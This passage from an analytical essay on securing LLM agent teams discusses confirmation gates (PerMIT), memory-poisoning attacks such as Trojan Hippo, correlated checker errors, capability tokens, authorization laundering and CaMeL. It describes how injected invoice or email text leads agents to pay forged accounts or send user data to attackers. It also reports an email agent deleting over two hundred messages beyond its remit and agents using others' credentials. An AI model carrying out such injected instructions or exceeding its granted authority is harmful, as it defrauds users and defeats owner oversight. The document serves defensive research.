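The replies are deliberately uninformative. If a failed search produced an error, an attacker could influence the planning model by controlling which searches failed.

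Suppose the owner types "Pay the supplier's June invoice". The Payer uses Fill to look for the account number and receives a handle. When the Payer passes the handle to the payment tool, the gate shows the owner the exact number, its source and the task. If the owner rejects it, the payment does not happen. If the owner accepts, PerMIT saves a new trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool, and the original invoice remains untrusted.

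In Clark and Wilson's terms, the gate is a transformation procedure under C5. It takes an unconstrained item and either rejects it or produces a constrained one. An expert can certify it for every possible input because it only has to show the text accurately, record the decision and copy exactly what the owner accepted. PerMIT achieves this by changing what "valid" means, so that a valid account number is one that somebody accepted for payments, whether or not it belongs to the supplier.

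### The Action Integrity theorem

PerMIT's main security result concerns calls to sensitive tools, such as the payment tool. For every call to a sensitive tool t with arguments v1, ..., vk, each argument vi satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- the user typed exactly vi, or
- the user accepted exactly vi for t, during this call or earlier.

The theorem holds for sessions of any length and any attack within the model. The planning model may behave in any way, and the quarantined reader may even be hostile. It rests on four assumptions:

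- Labels depend only on the channel through which content arrived.
- Nobody can alter a stored item, so a change of trust always creates a new copy.
- The gate shows exactly the text that will reach the tool.
- The user accepts a value only if they intend that exact value for that tool.

The proof is an induction like Clark and Wilson's. An empty store satisfies the theorem, and after that neither untrusted content nor the planning model's own notes ever create authority. A value can therefore reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it, accepted it earlier or accepts it now. Every handle must go through the gate, even if the hidden text matches something the user has already approved.

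The researchers checked the theorem for a single user in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some details of batch approvals remain paper proofs. (A second theorem, on what else untrusted memory can influence, belongs to a later section.)

A proof about a design does not guarantee that the installed software follows it, so the certifier in C2 would have to read the actual code. The same researchers found an example in another system, a "provable policy" that was supposed to block outgoing messages after an agent had read untrusted email. The email search tool recorded the danger in one place, while the sending tool checked another. As a result, two of 20 attacks succeeded with GLM-5 in each of two memory configurations.

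### Approved values and approved transactions

The theorem covers each value separately. Suppose the owner has accepted account X for a small supplier and, on another day, an amount of £9,000 for a large one. The Payer could then send £9,000 to account X without opening the gate again. The owner approved both values for the payment tool but never approved that payment.

Clark and Wilson's procedures protect the whole transaction. A posting program, for example, records a debit and its matching credit together. *PerMIT* acknowledges that its approvals are not tied to a task, a purpose, a time or the other arguments of a call. For payments, the company should probably use TMA-NM's single-use approvals, which cover the account and the amount together, even though the owner would have to give more approvals.

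The theorem also does not cover whether the Payer should have called the tool at all. If a sensitive tool takes no arguments, such as one that cancels all pending orders, the gate has no values to check.

A careless approval can do more damage when it covers a whole summary. PerMIT lets the user accept text for "reasoning", which allows the planning model to read it. A misleading summary could then influence later plans, and in the basic version the agent may also pass that text to read-only tools. The rules for sensitive tools still apply, but the planning model may combine approved values in ways that help the attacker.

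### Results on Trojan Hippo

*PerMIT* reports tests on Trojan Hippo, a 2026 benchmark by Das, Piet and colleagues. An attacker sends an email that an agent reads and stores. When the user mentions a sensitive topic in a later session, such as a diagnosis or a bank balance, the stored text is meant to make the agent send the user's message to the attacker.

The researchers tried several ways of deciding at the gate. Each cell below gives attack success and then usefulness, both in per cent. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of seven scores on legitimate tasks, so it is zero if any score is zero.

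| Decision at the gate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 / 96 | 10 / 91 | 10 / 90 | 0 / 86 |
| Simulated user who is always right | 0 / 96 | 0 / 91 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 86 |
| The agent's own model | 0 / 90 | 0 / 87 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 79 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0 / 80 | 0 / 77 | 0 / 67 | 0 / 73 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0 / 77 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 80 |
| No PerMIT, ordinary memory search | 0 / 82 | 10 / 67 | 80 / 54 | 20 / 99 |

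No attack succeeded when a language model decided at the gate, and this held for three further models. But the first row suggests that the gate's decisions blocked few attacks. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, which is two of the benchmark's 20 test cases. For Kimi K2.5, the rest of the design alone cut attack success from 80% to 10%. In some cases the quarantined reader returned clean text or refused, so nothing harmful reached the gate.

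The test therefore supports PerMIT's separation of planning from untrusted text more than it supports the model verifiers. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt their text to the verifiers, and they call this an open question. Each configuration had 20 cases, so any single zero in the table is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

Usefulness depended heavily on which model decided requests at the gate. The agents' own models rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests, and the two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better than the smaller one, and it cut Kimi K2.5's score from 90 to 50.

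PerMIT was also not the best choice for every model. GPT-5.4 scored 99 with ordinary memory search and 86 with PerMIT and a perfect user. A simpler defence used a language model to inspect each retrieved item and drop suspicious ones. It scored 91 on GPT-5.4 and also stopped every attack, but it let through 5% of attacks on GLM-5. PerMIT uses a different reader from these systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its gate.

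### Whoever confirms

An obvious objection is that the gate only moves the problem of recognising a forged account number from the Bookkeeper to the owner. PerMIT's theorem assumes that the owner's decision is sound, and the researchers did not test human reviewers.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 already ask users to approve actions as the agent works. They argue that frequent approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines", and note that a single coding task can produce dozens.

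*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do, for example because it gave only the name of a script. The study covers only reported problems, so it does not show how often approval works.

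*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. If so, a system that learns the user's preferences from them would loosen its checks for the wrong reason.

If every request from PerMIT's gate went to a person, that person would have many to answer. In tests with three of the models, the gate opened between 98 and 125 times over 120 simple legitimate checks, or about once per check. Reusing earlier approvals reduces the number of requests over time. But the planning model may send repeated requests about a value the user has rejected, and PerMIT doesn't limit how often.

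Replacing the person with a model removes the fatigue but brings back the certification problem. The verifier reads text that an attacker may have written, and Wang and colleagues point out that the attack on the agent could also work on the verifier. The verifier has a narrower task than the Bookkeeper because it checks one value for one tool, but nobody can certify it for every input either.

Cuadros and colleagues face the same choice when deciding which memories their agents should share. Automatic tests select for what they can measure, which leaves out honesty and good judgement. A human reviewer can consider those but becomes a bottleneck and brings personal bias. An agent on their team fabricated something even after human review had begun, and the team added a rule about when agents should abstain.

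A gate cannot create knowledge, as the objection says, but it still helps if it moves the decision to someone who can check it. With a gate, the owner doesn't have to worry about every text that any agent reads. The owner only has to check a single number, knows which invoice it came from and can phone the supplier.

The gate's design affects whether the owner will make that call. The gate could show the supplier's previous account number beside the new one, or the name the bank holds for the account. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes, for future studies to test, that people review requests more closely when they see an action's effects and less closely as requests accumulate in a session. These hypotheses suggest keeping requests few and informative.

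The company could use ordinary software to approve any payment whose account number and supplier match the approved list and whose amount matches an order. The owner would then confirm only new or changed accounts, which might mean a few phone calls a year for a dozen regular suppliers. The owner might be tempted to let the Planner confirm these accounts during a holiday, but then a language model would again be deciding what enters the books.

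## Separation of duty when the checkers are similar models

If the Planner confirms new suppliers' accounts while the owner is away, one agent approves each account and another sends the money. This looks like separation of duty, the principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Clark and Wilson's rule C3 requires it, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces it to accounting and financial work.

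Separation of duty is meant to make fraud require collusion. A clerk who invents a supplier cannot pay it without a colleague's help, and the colleague may refuse or report the attempt. It also catches honest mistakes, because two people seldom misread the same digit. Both benefits depend on the fourth assumption, that separate checkers err independently.

Two agents built on the same model can fail together without colluding. An invoice worded to mislead the Payer may mislead the Planner for the same reason, even if the two agents never exchange a message. Agents that do exchange messages can also, in effect, approve their own requests by routing them through each other, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing.

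### What independent errors are

Suppose checkers A and B review the same forged invoices. Their errors are independent if

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses).

If A and B fail independently, learning that A missed a forgery does not change the chance that B missed it too. For a larger group, the same product rule must hold for every subset of checkers.

If each of two checkers misses 20% of forgeries and their misses are independent, 4% of forgeries get past both. If they always miss the same forgeries, 20% get past both, so the second checker adds nothing. The share that gets past both is 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

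Separate accounts stop the Payer from using the Planner's permissions, separate roles limit what each agent may do, and separate sessions keep one agent's context out of the other's. None of these changes how the same model interprets the same invoice. The two sessions may also retrieve the same bad note from shared memory.

Because a model's answers vary randomly, repeated runs of the same model are slightly independent of each other. Jing gave each of three models the same 150 cases five times, and all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. But this variation did not make the models good checkers. Their instructions required explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and 59 of the cases were disguised dangerous commands. Judged by the majority of its five answers, Claude Opus 5 let 53 of these through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let 56 through, and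 GPT-6 Astra let all 59 through. At least 50 therefore got past all three models.

That overlap is about what independent errors would produce at such high miss rates, so it isn't evidence of correlation. It does show that a committee of poor checkers fails even if their errors are independent. The figures also count a request for confirmation as letting the command through, since an agent might answer its own request. A person would probably have stopped some of those commands.

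The company could measure the correlation between its own checkers' errors by giving both the same 200 forged invoices. If each missed 40 and their errors were independent, about 8 forgeries would get past both. If 30 got past both, the second checker would have caught only a quarter of what the first one missed.

### Endorsements and dispute panels

*PerMIT* extends its single-user confirmation gate to a community that shares memory. When a user accepts an item's exact text for a particular tool, the system signs and logs the decision and counts it as one endorsement. After N endorsements for that tool, the item becomes "community-confirmed", and other users' agents can use it with that tool without asking for confirmation. The small company has too few reviewers to reach N on its own, but other customers of the same supplier might already have endorsed the supplier's account number.

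Several rules make it harder to manufacture endorsements. Each identity counts only once for a given text, however often it accepts it. The endorsers must come from several groups, such as different organisations. Changing even one digit creates a new text with no endorsements. Promotion happens only after a fixed period, which gives other reviewers time to object.

A single rejection normally freezes promotion and opens a dispute, which a panel decides. The panel consists of the first k eligible users who later want the item and have not judged it before. Each user's verdict is their decision whether to accept the item for their own use. In the main configuration, k is 31, and 20 acceptances clear the item while 12 rejections remove it from the shared tier, so a full panel always reaches exactly one outcome. While the dispute is open, users may still confirm the item for themselves.

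Panels would probably be common. The simulations assume that an honest reviewer accepts a good item 90% of the time. If reviewers make mistakes independently, the probability that ten in a row accept a good item is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so about 65% of good items would go to a panel before collecting ten endorsements.

### The bound on promoting a poisoned item

*PerMIT* proves that one attempt to promote a poisoned item succeeds with probability at most

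(1 − q_pre)^(N − f) + Σ C(k − f_s, h) (1 − q_pan)^h q_pan^(k − f_s − h).

The sum runs from h = m − f_s to h = k − f_s, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main simulation |
|---|---|---|
| N | Endorsements needed for promotion | 10 |
| f | Identities the attacker ever controls | 2 |
| f_s | Attacker's identities that ever qualify for a panel | 1 |
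| k | Most verdicts a panel can take | 31 |
| m | Acceptances that clear a disputed item | 20 |
| h | Honest panel members who accept the poisoned item | 19 to 30 |
| q_pre | Lowest chance that an honest reviewer rejects it before a dispute | 0.6 |
| q_pan | Lowest chance that an honest panel member rejects it | 0.6 |

The first term covers promotion without a dispute. The attacker supplies f endorsements, so the other N − f reviewers must all miss the poison. The sum covers promotion after a dispute. The attacker supplies f_s acceptances, so at least m − f_s honest panel members must also accept.

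Suppose promotion needs ten endorsements, the attacker controls three identities, and each honest reviewer catches 80% of poisoned items. A poisoned item is then promoted only if seven honest reviewers miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability that all seven miss it is 0.2^7, or about 0.000013. If they always err together, seven reviewers are no better than one, and the probability is 0.2, more than 15,000 times higher.

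Partial correlation between reviewers also makes review much less reliable. Suppose the first of seven reviewers misses 20% of poisoned items, and each later reviewer misses 70% of the items that all earlier reviewers missed. The probability that all seven miss a poisoned item is then 0.2 × 0.7^6, or about 0.024.

The proof defines q_pre and q_pan as minimum catch rates given everything that has already happened, including other reviewers' misses, so it does not need to assume independence. In the partly correlated example, q_pre is therefore 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the first term rises to 0.7^7, or about 0.08. If reviewers always err together, q_pre is zero and the bound rules out nothing. The theorem holds in every case, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the correlation between reviewers' errors, which somebody has to measure.

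The minimum catch rate is difficult to measure. It must hold for the weakest honest reviewers an attacker can reach, so a good average is not enough. According to *PerMIT*, tests with planted items can show that an assumed catch rate is too high but cannot confirm that it is right.

The bound also covers only one attempt. An attacker can make another by rewording the item, and reviewers who accepted the old wording may endorse the new one. With the values in the table, the bound is 0.896% per attempt, so the bounds for 100 rewordings add up to nearly 90%. Limiting submissions slows the attacker down but doesn't reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds.

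### Better reviewers or more of them

The researchers simulated five billion promotion attempts. All nine attack strategies stayed below the bound, including some that stopped or resubmitted depending on how reviews were going.

They concluded that the quality of the reviewers, more than the size of the quorum, limits how safe the system can be. The reason is that N does not appear in the panel term. In the main simulation, that term contributes 0.83 of the 0.896 percentage points, and no quorum can remove it. Putting other catch rates into the same formula gives:

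| Catch rate of honest reviewers | Bound without a dispute | Bound after a dispute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 43% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.90% |
| 80% | 0.0003% | 0.00003% | 0.0003% |

Enlarging a very small quorum still helps. With a 40% catch rate before a dispute and 60% on the panel, raising N from 3 to 14 lowers the bound from about 61% to 1%. In a simulated community of 120 users, this increase added only 0.64 approvals per user on average. Sharing endorsements saved each user 2.36 approvals, or 38%, compared with checking everything alone.

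When the researchers made the reviewers' verdicts correlated, the bound on promotion and the risk of wrongly removing a good item both rose. They take this as a reason to draw reviewers from different models and users.

These simulations are good evidence that the protocol behaves as the formula predicts. But the reviewers were random draws with preset catch rates, so the results cannot show how often real models miss a poisoned item or how often they miss the same one.

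### Communities of up to 90 agents

In the live tests, communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 language-model agents worked on simulated customer-support tasks for a telecoms company, saved what they had learned and reviewed each other's saved items. In each community, agents from a single model family did all the exploring, checking and reviewing. The researchers then gave the confirmed items to new agents and tested those agents on 24 other tasks, twice each.

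The scores below are percentages for the communities of 90. The manual is a set of instructions written by experts. Unfiltered sharing skips the community's confirmation step.

| Model | No shared knowledge | Manual | PerMIT | Unfiltered sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 79 | 80 | 88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79 | 74 | 89 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 100 |

Across all four community sizes, PerMIT's shared knowledge raised scores by 13.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.2 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 had little room to improve, and its 0.5-point gain could easily be due to chance. None of the models improved on banking tasks, where agents could already look up most of what they needed.

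Unfiltered sharing scored higher with every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unfiltered store held 71 items and PerMIT's held 48, so the confirmation step may have kept out useful knowledge as well as bad. The two stores also differed in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

As the community grew from 24 to 90 agents, the number of shared items grew at least fourfold, but reviews per agent rose only from 13.9 to 14.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell for the other two models.

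The communities also received 12 items containing injected instructions and promoted none of them. This is encouraging because every reviewer in a community ran on the same family of model. However, with only 12 attempts, the true promotion rate could still be as high as about 24%. Nobody adapted the items to get past the reviewers, and the test counted promotions, not how many reviewers each item fooled. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the reviewers' errors were independent.

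### Do different models have the same preferences?

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) offers indirect evidence about how alike such agents are. Three agents judged each other's answers, and Liu tracked how strongly each favoured five ways of reasoning, such as working step by step or citing evidence. All three ran on DeepSeek-chat, but one was instructed to prefer structured answers, another to prefer evidence, and the third had neutral instructions.

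The agents had nearly the same preferences despite their different instructions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents divide their preferences in identical proportions, ranged from 0.966 to 0.993. It was still 0.972 when the agents used three model families (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

These numbers overstate how similar the agents were. Any two agents that spread their preferences fairly evenly over five options score high on this measure. Given the spreads Liu reports for the DeepSeek agents, even unrelated preferences would have scored roughly 0.91 to 0.94.

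Liu also measured "contagion", meaning how far an agent's preferences moved after another agent had judged its answers for 20 rounds. This matters for separation of duty because a checker that keeps correcting a worker might make the worker more like itself. But preferences moved by a similar amount when coin flips replaced the judges. In one comparison the average shift was 0.202 with real judges and 0.134 with coin flips, and in another the shift was larger with coin flips.

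A majority vote of three judges reduced the shift by about 69% over four runs. Liu attributes this to averaging, since the judges were too similar for diversity to explain it. Averaging would help the company if its checkers made random mistakes, but it would not correct a mistake they all share.

Liu also found larger shifts when agents from three families all had neutral instructions than when their instructions differed, so assigning different roles might help a little, but this result comes from a single run. Liu's findings are weak evidence about security, since two models can both favor step-by-step answers and still miss different forgeries. The wrong-account tests described at the start, which models from four developers failed, are more worrying.

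### What separation costs

Jing tested a system that separates duties without relying on several models to agree. A planner proposes an action, a gate made of ordinary software approves or rejects it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once and covers the exact bytes that will run. The share of disguised dangerous commands that got through fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with all of them. Without the operating system's sandbox, it was 30.8%.

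The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. Better configuration could presumably avoid many of these refusals.

When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost 31% of the records. A file lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Finding a recent approval in a log of 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds, which a redesign reduced to less than one millisecond.

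The gate used no model tokens, while a decision from a hosted model cost $0.22 on average. At that price, having ten models review an item would cost $2.20, though the most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

### Choosing checkers that fail differently

Using different model families is the easiest remedy, and it should remove mistakes peculiar to one model's training. PerMIT's groups do not guarantee different families, because they are based on facts such as organisation and deployment, and ten companies could all rent the same model. A weak model from another family may also lower the minimum catch rate that the bound depends on. The company should therefore choose checkers by testing them on the same forged invoices, because coming from different developers is little proof that two models make different mistakes.

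Evidence from outside the models is usually more useful than agreement between them. Even a simple software rule fails differently from a model. Jing points out that a rule can miss a reworded command that a model would recognise, while a model can be misled by authorised-sounding wording that has no effect on the rule.

The two outside confirmations that TMA-NM requires, such as a bank's account check and a business register, may not be independent. A fraudster could register a company with a name close to the supplier's and use the registration to open a bank account. Both checks would then pass because the company and account are real, and the money would go to the fraudster.

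A useful test is to ask what single event would make both sources wrong. The bank's check and a call to a phone number from an old contract would be a better pair, because a new registration does not change that contract. Ordinary software should also collect the bank's answer directly, because if the Planner reads both answers and reports that they match, both confirmations depend on one model again.

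A person can add knowledge that isn't in the text, such as how the supplier's accountant usually sounds on the phone. But an owner who reads only the Planner's summary may repeat its mistake, so the screen should also show the original invoice. Jing did not test human approval and warns that people can be persuaded too.

Similar models can still be useful as checkers if they are only allowed to object. In PerMIT's version of this rule, a reviewer who has already accepted a text can still reject it but cannot endorse it again. A Planner that can block payments but not approve accounts will not let through any forgery that the other checks would have stopped, however closely its errors match the Payer's. It will sometimes delay an honest payment, and a new supplier will have to wait until the owner returns from holiday and can make the call.

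## Capabilities and permissions that are written down as text

The owner might tell the Planner that the Payer may keep paying a certain supplier. The Planner saves the sentence "The owner has approved payments to this supplier," and the Payer later retrieves it and acts on it. But the Researcher could have saved an identical sentence after reading a misleading web page. The fifth of the six assumptions is that authority is separate from content, so nobody gains a permission by writing about it.

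### Capabilities and access lists

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The word dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a design for computers that run several programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's book on capability-based computers, the design used capabilities to solve several problems, including sharing, protection and the naming of objects. Each running computation had its own list of capabilities, and capabilities could exist only in such lists. A program could select an entry from its list but could not forge one.

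Most systems instead use access lists, each of which belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. A program asks for the resource by name, and the system checks whether the list includes that program. With an access list, the company's bank would record that the Payer may make payments, and the Payer would send the account number as text. With capabilities, the Payer would hold one token for each supplier's account and have no way to name any other account.

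*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different, though they can look like two ways of writing down the same table of rights. The difference matters most when one program acts on another's request.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

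Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to show which one it was using. The compiler had the right to overwrite the billing file even though the user did not. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen logical operators.

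In Hardy's capability solution, the compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user supplies a token for the output file. A user who has no token for the billing file can't supply one, so the compiler never needs to check a file name.

The Payer is in the compiler's position when it pays an account named in a shared note:

| Tymshare | The small company |
|---|---|
| The compiler may write to the system directory | The Payer may send the company's money |
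| A user supplies a file name | A note supplies an account number |
| The user may not write to the billing file | The note's writer may not send money |
| The operating system checks only the compiler's permission | The bank checks only the Payer's permission |

The capability solution also applies here. The owner could issue payment tokens that each work for one supplier's account. Notes could still discuss suppliers, but the Payer could pay only by choosing a token. A new supplier would need a new token, which software could create after the owner accepts the account number at a confirmation gate like PerMIT's.

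*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that issues a signed, short-lived token for each tool call. Before issuing a token, software checks seven conditions, including whether protected arguments, such as an account number, come from an acceptable source. An account number in an invoice still passes if the owner's request contains the same number. The model must also declare a purpose for the call. The system does not rely on the declaration being true, but uses it to prevent anyone from reusing the token for a different purpose.

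The token must stay out of the shared store. If software saved it there as text, any agent that retrieved it could copy it, much as the agents in the credential tests used other people's logins. It is safer for software to keep the tokens, as Dennis and Van Horn's lists did, and let the model choose among them by a short reference.

### Permissions that drift in memory

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where text that should only be evidence is used to choose, approve or trigger an action. A summary can also distort a genuine permission, even when no outsider is involved.

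Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite a case from February 2026 in which software compressed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review. They built a benchmark, EAL-BENCH, to measure such failures.

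In each test, a "writer" model reads the history of an organisation and keeps a memory of who may do what. An "executor" model later receives a request, with only that memory to work from. A hidden program works out the correct permissions from the same history. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, so that one is authorised and the other is not.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows this to lunches only. Later, a purchasing record, which cannot grant permission, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds the refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

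Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. With correct memories, both executors carried out every authorised request and no unauthorised one, so later errors point to the memory. These are the average results:

| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
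| Structured records, written once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, updated as events arrive | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, updated as events arrive | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Most shared stores resemble the last two rows, because agents add to them over time without rereading everything. Permissions kept in structured records were still unreliable, because a model decided what to record. In finance, updated records wrongly showed up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted.

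Once a false permission was in memory, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executor carried out only 1 of 390 unauthorised requests. Using a different executor made little difference. A more careful Payer would therefore be little help if the store falsely recorded that the owner had approved a payment.

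Unauthorised requests looked permitted for two main reasons. Sometimes the writer treated a restatement of an old permission as a new one. In generated purchasing histories, 0.5% of unauthorised requests looked permitted when the history never repeated an outdated permission, compared with 17.5% when it repeated one twice and 13.4% when it did so four times. In other cases, the writer tried to save a real change but produced an invalid update, so the old permission stayed in force.

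Agents' own logs caused similar mistakes. When the executor's decisions were added back to the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 in a control group. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but after three rounds the share of authorised requests carried out was 14.3 points lower than in the control group.

The percentages probably overstate the risk in an ordinary office. The histories were synthetic and deliberately full of outdated or unauthoritative statements, and the paired requests tested narrow distinctions. The replacement experiment is harder to dismiss because it isolates the memory as the cause.

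### What the defences cost

Cerruti and colleagues tried four main defences on structured records that the writer updated as events arrived. They pooled the results in different ways, so the baselines below differ slightly.

| Defence | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record only if all its sources may grant permissions | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
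| The model extracts changes and software applies them | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Tell the writer to record only what an approver granted | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history at regular intervals | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

Filtering by source deleted genuine permissions whose records also cited a colleague. It also kept records that cited the right approver but gave the wrong scope or expiry. An origin label has the same limitation, because it can show that the owner said something about a supplier but not that the summary reports it correctly.

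The instruction to the writer worked well in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. More of the writers' updates there were malformed, so more outdated permissions stayed in place.

Rebuilding was the best of the four, though writers had to read up to three times as much text. The timing of the rebuild also mattered. In one small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading restatements, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

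For the few permissions that matter most, the company could avoid reconstructing approvals from prose by having the owner enter each one in a form. Someone would still have to translate "lunches only" into the form's fields. Software could then keep the approvals in a register that agents can read but not edit. EAL-BENCH did not test such a register, but the correct memories in the replacement experiment played much the same role.

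### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A register settles what the Payer may do in general. A system called CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls what happens within one task. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern. If the owner writes "Pay the supplier's June invoice", CaMeL works roughly as follows:

1. **Plan.** A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a short program: find the June invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and call the payment tool.
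2. **Run.** Ordinary software runs the program. The privileged model never sees the results, so text in the invoice cannot change the plan.
3. **Read.** When a step requires understanding the invoice, a quarantined model without tools extracts the values.
4. **Track.** Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. The account number's record points to the invoice.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the arguments. The payment tool's policy might accept only account numbers from the owner's approved list.

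CaMeL calls the records in step 4 "capabilities", but they are closer to labels. They describe a value's history and give its holder no rights, so nobody may pay an account just because they hold its number.

The plan and the policy protect against different attacks. The fixed plan prevents an invoice from adding a second payment, but it can't prevent payment to a false account number, since the plan is to pay whatever number the invoice contains. Only the policy can stop that payment. As *SPA* notes, CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

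*ToolFence* (2026) applies a similar idea to permissions. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model works out the smallest set of capabilities that the user's request needs. The request itself must justify any capability that could change something. For example, a request to summarise an invoice would not permit the agent to pay it.

### When the plan depends on memory

Persistent memory complicates step 1. Girrens and Wang illustrate this in *SPA* with a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the planning model reads the stored invoice, any hostile text in it reaches the model that CaMeL is meant to shield. Without any information from Monday, the model cannot identify which invoice the user means.

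Their solution is to give the planning model a description of each stored item instead of its contents. Monday's planner writes the description before any tool runs, so the description contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner uses the description to choose the item. Before the plan runs, software checks the invoice's stored label to determine whether the plan may use the invoice for a payment. The software fetches the invoice only while running a plan that has passed this check.

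The test used 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, split into conversations of two to five requests. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside data to a tool that required trusted data, as the company must do when it pays a new supplier.

The test is much less informative about the benefit. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the checks and 0.2% with them. Even when the planner could read the stored contents, the rate without the checks was only 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks were a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory.

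In a team of agents, an attacker could also use the descriptions to influence the Planner. A description is trustworthy in *SPA* because a planner wrote it from a trusted request. If the Bookkeeper describes an invoice after reading it, the description may repeat text that an attacker put in the invoice to mislead the Planner. Software should therefore label that description as untrusted too, and the Planner could no longer safely use it to choose a plan.

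### How much work CaMeL still gets done

With recent models, CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when its policies are enforced. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, using Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them.

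ELBA lets an agent read data and then decide what to do next, but reduces what the agent may do after it has read something untrusted. It completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies, but its greater flexibility made it about three times slower than CaMeL.

Both systems resisted all the ordinary attacks even with their policies off, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated the worst case for ELBA by forcing the agents that read hostile text to obey it. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none did with them. The policies are therefore worth having if one assumes some attack will eventually mislead the model.

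CaMeL did far worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks and the fourth completed 10%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the same would be true of an agent that took no actions.

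They attribute the failure to CaMeL's fixed plan, which can't adapt to harmless instructions that are part of the task, such as a shopping site asking the agent to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so earlier results on AgentDojo made fixed plans look more practical than they are. The four models are old, and a better planner might foresee some of these steps, but it could not foresee all of them.

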